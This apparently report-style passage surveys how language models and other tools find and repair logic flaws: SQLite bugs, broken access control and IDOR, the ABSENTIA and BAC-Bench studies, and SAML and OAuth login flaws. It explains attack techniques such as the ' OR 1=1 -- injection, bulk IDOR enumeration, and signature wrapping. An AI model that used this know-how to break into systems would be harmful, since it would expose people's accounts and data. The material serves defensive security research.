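The researchers ran each method three times on each bug and counted a bug once if any run found it. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and received its score only afterwards. It got credit if an input produced different outputs or return values in the fixed and unfixed versions of the program. This grading is itself differential testing, with the fixed version as the reference.

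| Method | Found blind (of 21) | Found with the invariant (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 13 in reading the code, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

Code review and proofs improved greatly once the model was given the invariant, so not knowing it is evidently a large part of the difficulty. The improvement probably overstates that part, because telling the model which rule SQLite breaks also indicates roughly where in the code to look, which helps it search for the bug as well as recognize it.

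Fuzzing found only one bug even with the invariant. An oracle can only check behavior that occurs, and generated inputs may never meet the narrow conditions that trigger a bug, such as the 65,536 slices in FFmpeg. Programmers have also fuzzed SQLite heavily for years, so the bugs that remained may be unusually hard to find by fuzzing.

Better use of the invariant might help. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a system in which an agent writes invariants into the code and a fuzzer favors inputs that come closer to breaking them. Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading agent systems on two benchmarks. Those benchmarks probably contain mostly bugs that sanitizers can confirm, so the result may not carry over to logic flaws, but it is still a reason not to conclude from Anthropic's figures that fuzzers can't use an invariant.

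The researchers also gave the blind code-review task to nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this rise may come from memorization, because the bugs and their fixes were public. SecurityLab's *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (2026) reports that newer models recalled some of the bugs when the researchers asked each model about them without showing it the code.

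The choice of programs limits the results more seriously. Seventeen of the 21 bugs come from two projects, and all four projects handle databases, images or compressed data. Published standards and documentation describe much of what such software should do, and a model may know them well. None of these libraries has to check which customer owns an invoice, so the blind score of 11 is a poor guide to how often a model would notice a missing ownership check. The scoring also did not penalize false alarms, which matter a great deal to anyone reading the reports.

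Memory is less likely to explain the models' other findings. The models found 316 more bugs in the old versions of the test programs. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and 127 were still being reported to the developers. In separate work on current software, code review found a flaw in a macOS helper program that runs with full administrator rights. SecurityLab reports that any local user could exploit the flaw to change the ownership of system files and take control of the computer. Code review also found that an attacker could swap the firmware in Caliptra, an open-source chip security project, after the system checked it but before it loaded.

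Using the proof method, the model found more than 100 errors in the part of Linux that checks whether small user-supplied programs are safe to run inside the kernel. One error, present since 2020, came from misapplying a rule that a certain memory address can never be zero. The code applied the rule to a comparison of only the last 32 bits, which can all be zero even when the full 64-bit address isn't. As a result, Linux approved programs that could read memory they shouldn't.

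The model also found several dozen violations of Rust's safety guarantees. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that the compiler accepts as safe even though the program reads memory it has already freed. The compiler doesn't crash or damage its own memory when it accepts the program. Miri, an existing checker, detects the bad read when it runs the program, but for seven years nobody had reported such a program. In both Linux and Rust, the model started with the well-known rule that approved programs must not misuse memory, so these discoveries are closer to the informed trials than to the blind ones.

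## Broken access control

Authentication checks who sent a request, and authorization checks whether that person may take the requested action. The shop's invoice page authenticates the customer but never checks whether she is authorized to read invoice 1043. Broken access control is any such failure to enforce who may do what to which resource.

### Authorization as a relation

Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, write an authorization policy as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which holds if user *u* may act on resource *r*. For the shop, it might be:

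permitted(*u*, *r*) holds if *u* owns invoice *r* or *u* works in the accounts department.

A fuller version also includes the action, because a customer may read her invoice but not change the amount due.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, separate the intended policy, *P*, from the policy that the code actually carries out, *P*′. Each either allows or denies any request *q*. The application is vulnerable if this set contains at least one request:

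{*q* : *P*(*q*) = deny and *P*′(*q*) = allow}

When the code instead denies a request that the policy allows, the result is an ordinary malfunction, such as a customer being unable to open her own invoice. A tool can work out *P*′, the policy the code enforces, by reading or running the code. The intended policy, *P*, is harder to determine because few developers write it down, and Liu and colleagues point out that the source code is often its only real specification. A tool may therefore have to infer the intended policy from code that implements it incorrectly.

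Sometimes the code has no check, and sometimes its check tests the wrong thing. The shop could compare the invoice's owner with a customer number in the request, which an attacker can change, instead of the number tied to the login. It could also let every employee open a page meant only for the accounts department. Kanboard, a project-management application, had a vulnerability in which a request could pair a file with a project it didn't belong to, so checking permission for the project didn't establish permission for the file. A search for missing checks would miss all of these flaws.

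Failures also differ in what they expose. In a function-level failure, a user can perform an operation that her role should not allow, such as a customer opening the shop's refund page. In an object-level failure, a user performs an operation she is allowed to use, but on an object she should not be able to access. The invoice page has an object-level failure called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which a user reaches another user's object by changing an identifier in a request. Sources use the term IDOR differently. The security firm NVISO treats IDOR as separate from broken access control, while CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory by US and Australian government agencies, extends the term to some function-level failures.

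IDOR is easy to exploit in bulk, because an attacker can write a short script that tries every invoice number in turn. A CISA advisory attributes a 2019 breach to IDOR that exposed more than 800 million financial files, including bank statements and mortgage documents. CISA recommends long random identifiers, which are hard to guess, but warns against relying on them for security. If the application doesn't check whether a user is allowed to see an invoice, anyone who obtains its identifier can still open it.

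### Two vulnerabilities in one file

Duarte and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two vulnerabilities in a single file of an invoicing application. A similar file for the shop might contain:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/search")
@login_required
def search_invoices():
    text = request.args["q"]
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE owner_id = ?"
        " AND memo LIKE '%" + text + "%'",
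        [current_user.id])

@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
        [number])
```

The line `@login_required` blocks anyone who hasn't logged in, so both functions authenticate the customer. The search function also restricts the results to her own invoices, but it is vulnerable to SQL injection because it pastes her search text straight into the database command. If she searches for `' OR 1=1 --`, the quotation mark ends the search text early, `OR 1=1` adds a condition that is always true, and the dashes make the database ignore the rest. The search then returns every customer's invoices.

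`show_invoice` selects the invoice by number alone, without checking who owns it. Adding `AND owner_id = ?` to the query and supplying `current_user.id`, as the search function already does, fixes this. The query is already safe from injection because the database treats whatever fills the question mark placeholder as a value, never as part of the command.

A data-flow rule for injection flags `search_invoices`, where `text` passes from `request.args` into the database command. It correctly accepts `show_invoice`, where the number reaches the database only through the placeholder. OWASP's *Authorisation of direct object references* likewise warns that an online bank that uses placeholders to stop injection must still check that the user holds the account.

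A rule that tracks where data flows can't express the requirement that users own the records they request. A cruder rule could flag every lookup that uses an ID supplied by the user, but it would also flag product pages, public notices and other records customers are supposed to see. It would also wrongly flag many private records, because code in another file may check ownership before the function runs. To call a check missing, an analyst has to know that nothing elsewhere in the application performs it.

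Even a complete search of the application wouldn't show whether `show_invoice` needs an ownership check. In a housing cooperative whose members have the right to inspect every bill, the code would be correct as written, and adding the check would wrongly block members from seeing each other's bills.

### Testing with two accounts

Testers who can run the application have a fairly simple way to look for insecure direct object references (IDORs). Suppose a tester sets up two customer accounts in a shop, Ana with invoice 1042 and Ben with invoice 1043. She logs in as both and records the request Ben's browser sends for his invoice. She then replaces Ben's session token, the secret string by which the server recognizes his login, with Ana's and sends the request again. If the server refuses, it made some check, but if it returns Ben's invoice, she has probably found an IDOR.

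OWASP's testing guide, reproduced in Y-Security's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema* (2026), tells testers to do this for every request and every role, each time with two users of equal privilege. If the two users have different objects, the tester doesn't have to guess identifiers. Add-ons such as Autorize help automate the work in Burp Suite, a program that intercepts and alters web traffic.

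An automated tool can replay thousands of requests and compare the replies, but it can't determine which differences are intended. Two customers, Ana and Ben, should get the same product catalog and different invoices. If they share a business account, they should perhaps get the same invoices too. The testing firm AppSec Labs therefore asks clients for accounts in every role and a description of which functions each role should be able to use. CISA warns that not all web scanners can detect insecure direct object references (IDOR), and that those that can may need custom rules.

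NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* describes how the company's testers determine what each role in an application should not be able to do. They learn what the application is for, identify its roles, and list specific forbidden actions for each role. They then send the list to the client, who corrects it and adds cases that the testers missed.

One client's application handled leave requests for two teams, each with its own manager. The testers wrote down that a manager should not be able to download the other team's attachments. They recorded one manager opening a document that an employee had uploaded, then repeated the request from the other manager's account, and the application returned the document. The document's long random identifier did not prevent this because the testers already had it from the first request. A test that only checked whether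 managers could download attachments would have passed, since they were supposed to be able to. The testers found the flaw because they had written down that each manager's access was limited to one team.

Comparing replies works less well when the attacker changes data. If Ana deletes Ben's invoice, the server may send only a short confirmation, or nothing. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues checked the database for the change. For unauthorized reading, they planted a random marker in the victim's record and checked whether it appeared in the attacker's reply, which is more reliable than measuring how similar two pages look. Both checks give clear results, but someone must first decide who the victim is and what the attacker should not be able to reach.

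### The OpenReview exposure

Many machine-learning conferences run peer review on OpenReview. Reviewers judge submissions anonymously, and an area chair oversees each paper's reviews. On November 27, 2025, the organizers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) learned that a flaw in OpenReview's programming interface revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs.

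According to Atoms, anyone could use the interface's search function for user profiles to list the members of a particular group, such as the reviewers of one submission, though only privileged users were meant to be able to do this. An organizer could legitimately make the same request and receive the same list, so the request was a breach only when the user lacked that privilege.

OpenReview fixed the flaw about an hour after ICLR heard of it, but someone had already copied the details of more than 10,000 submissions, and the data soon circulated online. ICLR reports that outsiders harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. One person posted public comments on 600 papers that identified their reviewers. In a later retrospective, ICLR (2026) dates the flaw to the start of the discussion period, three weeks before the mass copying. The organizers had received reports that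 people might have been exploiting it since November 11, so they couldn't tell which discussions were still trustworthy.

ICLR's organizers froze the discussions, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion period, and assigned a new area chair to each paper. The new chairs had to estimate how the discussion would have ended. ICLR found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that of earlier years, which suggests that the decisions held up reasonably well. The organizers could not restore the reviewers' anonymity. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* confirms that the flaw also affected other conferences.

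Seven weeks later a competing platform, HotCRP, had a similar failure. *Security notice 202601* (Kohler, 2026) explains that any author could download documents from other authors' submissions. An attacker downloaded documents from about 500 papers submitted to CCS, a computer security conference, before being stopped. A developer had introduced the flaw about three months earlier, in October 2025.

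### ABSENTIA and BAC-Bench

Testing with two accounts requires a running copy of the application, an account for every role, and a way to put the application into each state that matters. Reading the source code requires none of this, but an expert has to read a lot of it. Duarte and colleagues built ABSENTIA, which directs language-model agents through this reading, and BAC-Bench, a benchmark to measure how well ABSENTIA works.

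The benchmark consists of 30 publicly disclosed access-control vulnerabilities from 25 open-source web applications. Half are IDORs, and most of the rest are operations with no authorization check. The benchmark includes the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code for each vulnerability, and a human auditor checked the details. The applications are large, with a median of 151,000 lines of server code and 220 routes. The largest has 999 routes. A route is an address and type of request that the application answers, such as a request to view an invoice.

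ABSENTIA first maps these routes. One agent works out which programming framework the application uses and how the application generally decides who may see which records. Two others read the code and write search patterns that match how the application declares routes, reads input, checks logins and queries the database. An ordinary program then runs the patterns over the whole application and lists the code that belongs to each route.

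A separate agent then examines each route. It reads the code, follows calls into other files, and lists the invariants that the route should guarantee. For `show_invoice`, one would be that only the account that owns an invoice can read it. The agent then looks for the code that enforces the invariant and tries to describe a request that the application would accept but the invariant forbids, such as Ana's request for invoice 1043. If it can, it reports the invariant, the code involved and the request. Unlike Daikon and Waler, which inferred invariants by observing programs as they ran, ABSENTIA never runs the application.

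The researchers compared ABSENTIA with CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used static analyzers, and with an agent that used the same language model but received no map. They also tried a version of ABSENTIA that examined each route without stating invariants.

| Method | Known vulnerabilities found (of 30) | Average reports per vulnerable version | Share of sampled reports that a model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
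| CodeQL | 0 | not given | not given |
| Semgrep | 0 | 213 | not given |
| Agent without a map | 3 | 6 | 74% |
| Route by route, no stated invariants | 18 | 119 | 41% |
| ABSENTIA | 19 | 77 | 51% |

CodeQL and Semgrep scanned the code containing all of these vulnerabilities. Both have some authorization rules, but these check for a conventional guard, such as `@login_required`, and can't determine whether it is the right guard for the object the route returns.

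The agent without a map failed mostly because it stopped too early. It used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed steps, and it ended 24 of the 30 runs by signalling that it was finished. Sending the same model to every route raised the number of vulnerabilities found from 3 to 18. The model could evidently work out many of the missing rules when made to read the relevant code, so much of the difficulty was getting it to read that code.

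Stating and falsifying invariants found only one more vulnerability, which is within the normal variation between runs. It more clearly helped by cutting the number of reports by a third. It is uncertain whether it also made the reports more accurate. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed 51% of ABSENTIA's reports with the invariants and 41% without them. But when one of the researchers checked a smaller sample without knowing the model's verdicts, he confirmed 42% with the invariants and 43% without them. Someone who uses ABSENTIA on a typical application in the benchmark has to read 77 reports, about half of which are wrong. Some of the others may be real vulnerabilities that nobody has disclosed.

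When run on the fixed versions, ABSENTIA correctly stopped reporting 17 of the 19 vulnerabilities it had found. It still reported the other two, so it had probably flagged the right places for the wrong reasons.

ABSENTIA missed 11 vulnerabilities. For three of them, its mapping missed the vulnerable route, so no agent read it. In the other eight, an agent read the route but didn't report the flaw. A better model might help with those eight. ABSENTIA ran on MiniMax-2.5, a fairly modest model chosen because its weights can be downloaded, which lets companies keep private code on their own machines. Given the 27 mapped routes, the more capable Claude Sonnet 5 found 22 of the vulnerabilities, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5. When Sonnet 5 redid the mapping, it also missed the other three routes. Neither result shows how well the strongest models would do.

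Memorization probably doesn't explain the result. The earliest advisory dates from July 2025, and the MiniMax family's developers say its training data ends in June 2025, though they don't give that date for this exact version. The median audit cost $44 and the most expensive cost $316, nearly all of it for reading routes one by one.

The applications in BAC-Bench have users who own things, so it is better evidence about missing ownership checks than Anthropic's test on databases and compression libraries. Nobody gave ABSENTIA the policy of any application, so it had to infer who should be able to do what. It inferred enough to find most of the disclosed vulnerabilities without a person's help, though people still had to sort the reports.

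### Repairing the flaws

A repair has to block the attack without locking out legitimate users, which requires a more exact understanding of the access policy than noticing a flaw does. Liu and colleagues tested how well models could repair 46 known vulnerabilities from six applications. Their benchmark, BAC-Bench, is unrelated to the ABSENTIA benchmark of the same name. Each model received a description of the vulnerability and how to exploit it, so it didn't have to find the flaw. The researchers then ran the repaired application to check whether the attack still worked and authorized users could still do their work.

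Eight language models that had to answer in a single reply repaired 38% of the vulnerabilities on average. Over a third of the patches were too badly formatted to apply, so many of the failures had nothing to do with access control. Letting the models correct formatting errors raised the average to 51%, and letting them also request other files from the application raised it to 66%. Claude Code, an agent that can search the whole application, had the best result, at 79%.

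Access to other files matters because the policy is often spread across them. To check whether an account was disabled on XWiki, a platform for shared documents, one model tested a property called "disabled", which doesn't exist. XWiki records whether an account is "active", but the model hadn't been given the file that shows this.

Liu and colleagues also classified the errors in the failed patches. Of all 2,735 model-written patches that could be applied and compiled, 23% implemented the wrong policy on whom to let through, while only 6% put the check in the wrong place.

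The applications' own developers made similar mistakes. OpenEMR, a medical records system, let patients open other people's appointments by changing a number. The official patch looked up the requested appointment in the patient's own list and treated its position there as a yes or no. Positions start at 0, which PHP treats as "no", so the patch could refuse a patient access to the first appointment on the list. The mistake remained for nearly two years. Another OpenEMR patch blocked receptionists from writing prescriptions but also blocked doctors from doing so.

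Some of the models' patches were better than the official ones. Apache InLong, a system for moving data between applications, let users delete other people's data sources. Its developers added the missing check in 2023 but overlooked a related "force delete" function. Several models protected both functions, although their instructions mentioned only the first. The researchers confirmed that the second was still vulnerable after three years. Most of the 46 vulnerabilities are old enough to have been in the models' training data, but nobody had published the force-delete flaw.

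### Blocking attacks on a running application

An organization that can't change an application's code can still put a web application firewall in front of it to filter requests that resemble known attacks. But Ana's request for Ben's invoice has the same form as a request for her own, so the firewall has little information to distinguish them.

*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a filter that verifies the user's identity from the login token or session records, then reads the application's database to find out who owns the requested object. Databases often record ownership as a link from one table to another, such as from an invoice to a customer. In the shop, the filter would refuse Ana's request for invoice 1043 because the invoice is linked to Ben and Ana is not an administrator.

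On an intentionally vulnerable practice application, a web application firewall stopped 40% of attacks and blocked 25% of legitimate requests. BACGUARD stopped every attack and blocked at most 0.7% of legitimate requests. The test used only five attack scenarios, each repeated 30 times, so it is stronger evidence that BACGUARD is consistent than that it can handle varied attacks. BACGUARD also stopped the attacks that Ndebugre tried on five other applications, three of them real products with known vulnerabilities.

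BACGUARD can use a language model, but needed it for at most 12% of requests, mainly to check whether a reply contained another user's data. A standard policy engine was just as good at deciding whether to let a request through when Ndebugre gave it the same facts about identity and ownership. Without ownership data, BACGUARD can still verify logins and apply some role restrictions, but it can't reliably detect IDOR.

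Authorization also depends on more than ownership. In Kanboard, an administrator can create a task and share it with a colleague, but a rule that admits only owners would wrongly block that colleague. BACGUARD handled this case because Kanboard records project members in its database. When the database doesn't make the permission clear, BACGUARD can leave the decision to the application or to further review. Leaving it to the application offers no protection if the application lacks the check.

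## Single sign-on flaws and misread specifications

An ownership check on the shop's invoices works only if the login identified the customer correctly. If the login identifies Ana as Ben, the check passes and she can read his invoices. Many applications leave identifying users to another organization, through a public standard that thousands of applications follow. The shop's rule about invoices may be unwritten, but anyone can look up the rules of a login standard. Automated tools should therefore find flaws in these logins more easily, as long as the standard contains the rule that the software breaks.

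### How single sign-on works

Single sign-on lets a user log in to many applications with one account. It involves the user and her browser, the application, and an identity provider, such as Google or her employer, which holds her account and checks her password.

Companies often use a standard called SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) for single sign-on. Suppose the shop accepts logins from Ana's employer. When she tries to log in, the shop redirects her browser to the employer's identity provider, where she enters her password. The identity provider writes an assertion, a statement that gives her name and an expiry time, and signs it with a secret key. Her browser carries the assertion to the shop, which verifies the signature with the matching public key and logs her in under the name in the assertion. Without the signature, Ana could change the name to Ben's and log in as him.

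OAuth 2.0 lets one website use a person's data on another without learning her password. Websites also use it for logins, although its designers did not have logins in mind, as Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) point out in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*. A typical login has four steps:

1. The shop redirects Ana's browser to the identity provider and includes a random value called the state.
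2. Ana logs in there, and the identity provider redirects her browser back to the shop with the same state and a one-time code.
3. The shop sends the code directly to the identity provider and receives an access token in return.
4. The shop uses the token to fetch Ana's user ID.

OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, adds a signed ID token that identifies the user and the provider that issued the token.

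### Checks that an honest login never fails

Before the shop accepts a SAML assertion, it must check that the signature is valid, comes from a trusted key, and covers the statement the shop will use. It must also check that the assertion is current and meant for the shop. In OAuth, the shop must check that the returned state matches the one it gave to the same browser. The identity provider must check that it issued the authorization code to this shop and that the code hasn't been used before.

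A legitimate login passes all of these checks. If a programmer forgets one, customers can still log in and ordinary tests still pass, because the check would only have rejected messages that legitimate software doesn't send.

FastAPI SSO, a login add-on for Python websites, had such a gap. It sent out a random state value but accepted any value when the browser returned. An attacker could start a login with his own account at the identity provider and trick Ben's browser into finishing it. If the website linked new identities to whoever was logged in, the attacker could enter Ben's account from then on. The OAuth standard was right, but the programmers had not followed it. Snyk, the security company whose researchers found the flaw, notes in *How Cooked Are We?* (2026) that the add-on's documentation even recommended predictable state values, contrary to the standard.

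### Signature wrapping

A signature can be valid and still not cover the name that the application reads. SAML uses XML, a text format made of nested, labelled elements, and an XML signature can cover a single element, identified by its ID, almost anywhere in the document. One part of the shop's software finds that element and verifies the signature, and another part finds an assertion and reads the name. The first part usually reports only whether the signature is valid, not which element it covers. An attacker with one genuine assertion, even an expired one about himself, can add a forged assertion and arrange the document so that the first part finds the genuine one and the second part finds the forged one.

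Researchers had used this technique, called signature wrapping, against other web services before Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues applied it to SAML in *On Breaking SAML* (2012). They examined where in a document each part of the software reads its data. They then listed 24 ways to arrange the genuine assertion, the forged one and the signature, and used the list to guide their tests of 14 SAML products and libraries. Eleven, including Salesforce and an IBM security gateway, accepted forged assertions. A twelfth resisted wrapping but, in its Java version, accepted assertions with no signature. Only Microsoft SharePoint 2010 and SimpleSAMLphp resisted every test.

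The fault lay partly in the standard and partly in how programmers had applied it. SAML requires the signature to be inside the element that it signs. Many of the forged documents broke this rule, so frameworks that accepted them had not enforced the standard, but other forged documents complied with it. SAML also requires signatures to identify the signed element by its ID, and Somorovsky and colleagues blame this requirement for making the attack possible. Nothing specified how the code that verifies the signature should indicate which element it had verified to the code that reads the document.

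The remedy is to give the reader only the content that the verifier has checked, so that an attacker must forge a signature to forge a name. If the reader needs the whole document, the verifier can attach a random mark of *l* bits to the signed element, and the reader can reject any assertion without it. The attacker's chance of success is then at most the larger of the probability of forging a signature and the probability of guessing the mark, which is 2⁻ˡ.

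Salesforce first responded by rejecting any message with more than one assertion. The researchers could not get around this with handcrafted messages. A few months later they ran their own tool for generating forged documents, and it found a place they had missed for hiding an extra assertion. People had to work out that software must read the same element it verifies, but the program then searched the possible arrangements more thoroughly than they had.

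Programmers still make the same mistake. WorkOS's *SAML's rough quarter* (2026) describes nearly identical flaws in two unrelated open-source projects, the identity provider authentik and the monitoring platform OneUptime. OneUptime used one library to verify the first signature in the document and another to read the email address from the first assertion. authentik's *CVE-2026-47201* describes another wrapping flaw, which the project had to repair a few months after its first fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-18092 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a SAML library for Perl that searched the whole document for the user's identity instead of only the signed part.

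### Two parsers for one document

A parser turns a document's text into elements a program can use. If the verifier and the reader use different parsers, they may interpret the same document differently, as CouchDB's two JSON parsers did.

In 2024 GitHub was considering the open-source SAML library ruby-saml for its own logins, and invited selected bug bounty researchers to test it. One of them, known as ahacker1, and GitHub's Peter Stöckli each noticed while reading the code that it used two XML parsers to verify one signature. Both then asked whether a document could make the parsers find different signatures. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* (2025) reports that ahacker1 soon found a way, partly inspired by earlier published work on XML parsing, and that Stöckli found another with the help of a fuzzer.

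The attack worked because SAML signatures have two steps. The identity provider computes a hash of the assertion, a short value that changes if the assertion does. It writes the hash into a block called SignedInfo and signs that block. For an assertion *A*, a hash value *d* and a block *S*, a verifier must establish three things:

- hash(*A*) = *d*
- *S* contains *d*
- the signature on *S* is valid

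The library checked the first and last conditions, but took *S* from one parser and *d* from the other. In a forged document, *d* was the correct hash of a forged assertion, and *S* was a genuine signed block that contained a different hash. Both checks passed because neither required *d* to come from *S*. Taking *d* from the verified block would have made the library safe even with two parsers.

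This was a flaw in the library, because the format puts the hash inside the signed block to connect the two. Stöckli also blames the format's complexity and says that following the SAML specifications doesn't help programmers build secure software.

The fix of March 2025 kept both parsers, because removing one would have broken other people's software. In December, Zakhar Fedotkin of the security company PortSwigger showed that the parsers still disagreed in other ways. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* also describes a flaw in canonicalization, the step that puts XML into a uniform form before hashing. If a document contained a certain kind of relative address, canonicalization failed and returned an empty text, and the library accepted the hash of this empty text as the hash of the assertion. The signature standard had warned about such addresses, but said only that they "SHOULD" be converted,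 which in standards marks a recommendation and not a requirement. A patched version of ruby-saml and several PHP libraries were vulnerable, while two other established signature tools were not.

Language models have since found more of these flaws. Cyber Security News' *Claude AI Finds SAML Security Flaws* (2026) reports that a researcher at Oblique Security built a testing system around Claude Opus. The researcher gave the model a description of what an attacker could do, rather than a list of known bugs to reproduce, and required it to confirm suspected flaws with working attacks. The model found complete login bypasses in four projects, three of which involved signature wrapping.

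The best-known of the four is an authentik flaw described in *CVE-2026-57580 / GHSA-35v6-hv2g-6992*. An attacker could insert an XML comment, which programs are supposed to ignore, into a signed name. The signature remained valid, but authentik could read only the part of the name before the comment and log the attacker in as someone else. The flaw affected only installations that matched users by name or email address, which is not the default.

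### What the OAuth standard left out

Fett and colleagues found four attacks on OAuth while trying to prove it secure in a detailed mathematical model of browsers, servers and attackers. The most serious was the mix-up attack, which can affect any application that accepts more than one identity provider.

Suppose the shop accepts logins from an honest provider and from one that an attacker controls. Ana chooses the attacker's provider, which redirects her browser to the honest one. She logs in there, and the honest provider sends her back to the shop with a code. The shop has recorded that she chose the attacker's provider, so it sends the code there to exchange it for a token. The attacker can then use the code to log in to the shop as Ana. In another version, Ana chooses the honest provider and the attacker alters her first, unencrypted request.

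An attentive user might notice the unexpected redirect, but the shop has no way to detect it. The response carrying the code did not name the provider that issued it, because the standard did not require this. A shop that followed the standard would still be vulnerable, so the mix-up attack exploits a design flaw in OAuth.

Another of the attacks came from an error in the standard, which allowed the identity provider to redirect the browser by any available method and called the choice "an implementation detail". One of these methods, HTTP status code 307, makes the browser resend the data from the last form to the new address. If the provider redirects this way immediately after the user submits the login form, a malicious application receives the user's password. Fett and colleagues recommended that the standard require code 303, which drops the form data.

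To stop the mix-up attack, they proposed that the provider name itself in the response. The OAuth working group confirmed the attacks, and Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett set out this fix in *RFC 9207* (2022). The provider puts its address in a field called "iss", for issuer, and the application must reject the response if this differs from the address of the provider it expects. *RFC 9207* also credits a 2015 paper by Mainka, Mladenov and Schwenk with drawing attention to this class of attack.

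Fett and colleagues proved that OAuth, with their fixes, meets their definitions of secure authorization, authentication and session integrity (an attacker can't force a user into the wrong session). The proof assumes that websites follow the recommended practices, so it doesn't cover an application like FastAPI SSO that never compares the state. It also doesn't automatically cover OpenID Connect, which adds its own details. *The Web SSO Standard OpenID Connect* (2017) extended the formal analysis to that standard and described further versions of the mix-up attack that a similar check would have stopped.

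### A token from the wrong tenant

Microsoft Entra ID manages logins for organizations and gives each one a separate area called a tenant. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could use a token from his own tenant to enter almost any other. No public standard described this token, so outsiders had nothing to check it against.

Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on behalf of users. The email service, for example, could attach a signed Actor token to an unsigned request that named the user and the tenant. An old programming interface accepted such requests without properly checking that the Actor token came from the tenant named in the request. The interface had both tenant identifiers and only needed to compare them.

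While preparing conference talks about Actor tokens, Mollema changed one field after another to see which changes the interface would accept. He expected a refusal when he entered the ID of a different tenant, but as he writes in *One Token to rule them all* (2025), he received an error message suggesting that the token was valid and the user did not exist. The message was useful only because he knew that the request should have failed for a different reason. When he tried again with the ID of a real user in another of his test tenants, the interface returned the data.

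An attacker could have read user records without leaving any log, impersonated administrators, and taken over whole organizations. Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after Mollema reported it and detected no abuse. Practical 365 notes that the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0 and had gone undetected throughout Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program.

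A language model found a comparable flaw at WorkOS, a company that sells login services to other businesses. Users could log in with an emailed one-time code. WorkOS also let each client request a code for any user in its own environment, where the client could create a user with someone else's email address. The login page checked that the code was correct, but not which environment it belonged to, so the client could use it to log in to the real owner's account at another organization. WorkOS had not noticed the flaw because the two kinds of code seemed to have separate identifiers, but these referred to the same records.

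WorkOS's *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026) attributes many of its findings to values that are valid in isolation but not tied firmly enough to their context. Its prompt tells the model to trace how each credential is tied to a tenant, a user, a resource, an action and a time, and look for a missing link. WorkOS engineers based the prompt on their own reasoning about an earlier flaw, which models had missed when simply asked to look for security problems. The model also raised many false alarms, so WorkOS had to build a separate validation step to filter them.

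### How much standards and shared libraries help

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) keeps authentication failures in seventh place, but suggests that wider use of standard login frameworks is making them less common. OWASP had data on more than 2.8 million applications, but it acknowledges that the results mostly reflect what the industry can test for automatically. The results are therefore weak evidence about flaws like signature wrapping, which most automated tests probably don't cover.

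Conformance tests can detect omitted checks if they include messages that a correct application must reject. For example, the OpenID Foundation's tests for OpenID Connect include ID tokens with invalid signatures or the wrong issuer, and an application passes only if it refuses them. The test writers decide what an application must reject, so the tests cover only the forms of tampering they think of. Even an application that followed every rule in the OAuth standard in 2015 could have been open to the mix-up attack.

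Correcting a standard can remove a whole class of flaws, but only from software that adopts the correction. Under RFC 9207, applications can generally still accept responses without the new field. Signature wrapping has been harder to remove because each project has to make sure its reader uses the same data its verifier checked.

Shared libraries reduce the number of places where programmers can make that mistake. OneUptime joined two general-purpose libraries with its own code and repeated an error that researchers had described 14 years earlier. A flaw in a shared library exposes every product that uses it, as the ruby-saml flaws exposed GitLab, but a single fix to the library can protect all of those products.

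GitHub stopped using ruby-saml in 2014 and wrote its own implementation, in which bounty hunters found several vulnerabilities. GitHub writes in *Inside GitHub* that it remained concerned after each repair because the underlying causes were so varied. It then reviewed ruby-saml while considering a return to it, and found the parser flaws. These flaws allowed a complete login bypass that had gone unnoticed for years, even though the library was widely used. Maintained libraries are probably still the better choice for most companies, which can't afford GitHub's level of testing.

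### Checking code against the standard automatically

A language model can take the rules it needs directly from a published standard. Snyk tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 on four projects, including FastAPI SSO, in which its researchers had earlier found mistakes in how state was handled. They ran each prompt three times.

| What the prompt told the model | Flaws found (of 4) |
|---|---|
| Find vulnerabilities | 1 |
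| Find authentication vulnerabilities | 2 |
| Find OAuth and single sign-on vulnerabilities | 2 |
| Check that the state is present, unpredictable and tied to the browser session | 3 |
| Check the handling of state, using the OAuth security guidance in RFC 9700 | 3 |

The published guidance helped as much as the researchers' own statement of the rule. This is consistent with Anthropic's test on 21 logic bugs, in which supplying the invariant nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found. However, four known flaws are a very small sample, and Snyk says the experiment is not a benchmark.

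The remaining flaw was in Langfuse, a platform for monitoring AI applications. If an administrator left a certain setting empty, Langfuse passed an undefined value to its login library, which turned off the state check. The model had the right rule but wrongly assumed that the library would fall back on safe defaults. It corrected itself only after the researchers questioned that assumption.

Snyk then instructed the model to trace the consequences of each finding and have a second agent review it. With the most detailed prompt, the model found the Langfuse flaw without further help. However, its report cited the developers' fix, made about 13 days after the version under review, so the model had apparently used information about the fix as well as the code.

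## Cryptographic protocol flaws and formal verification

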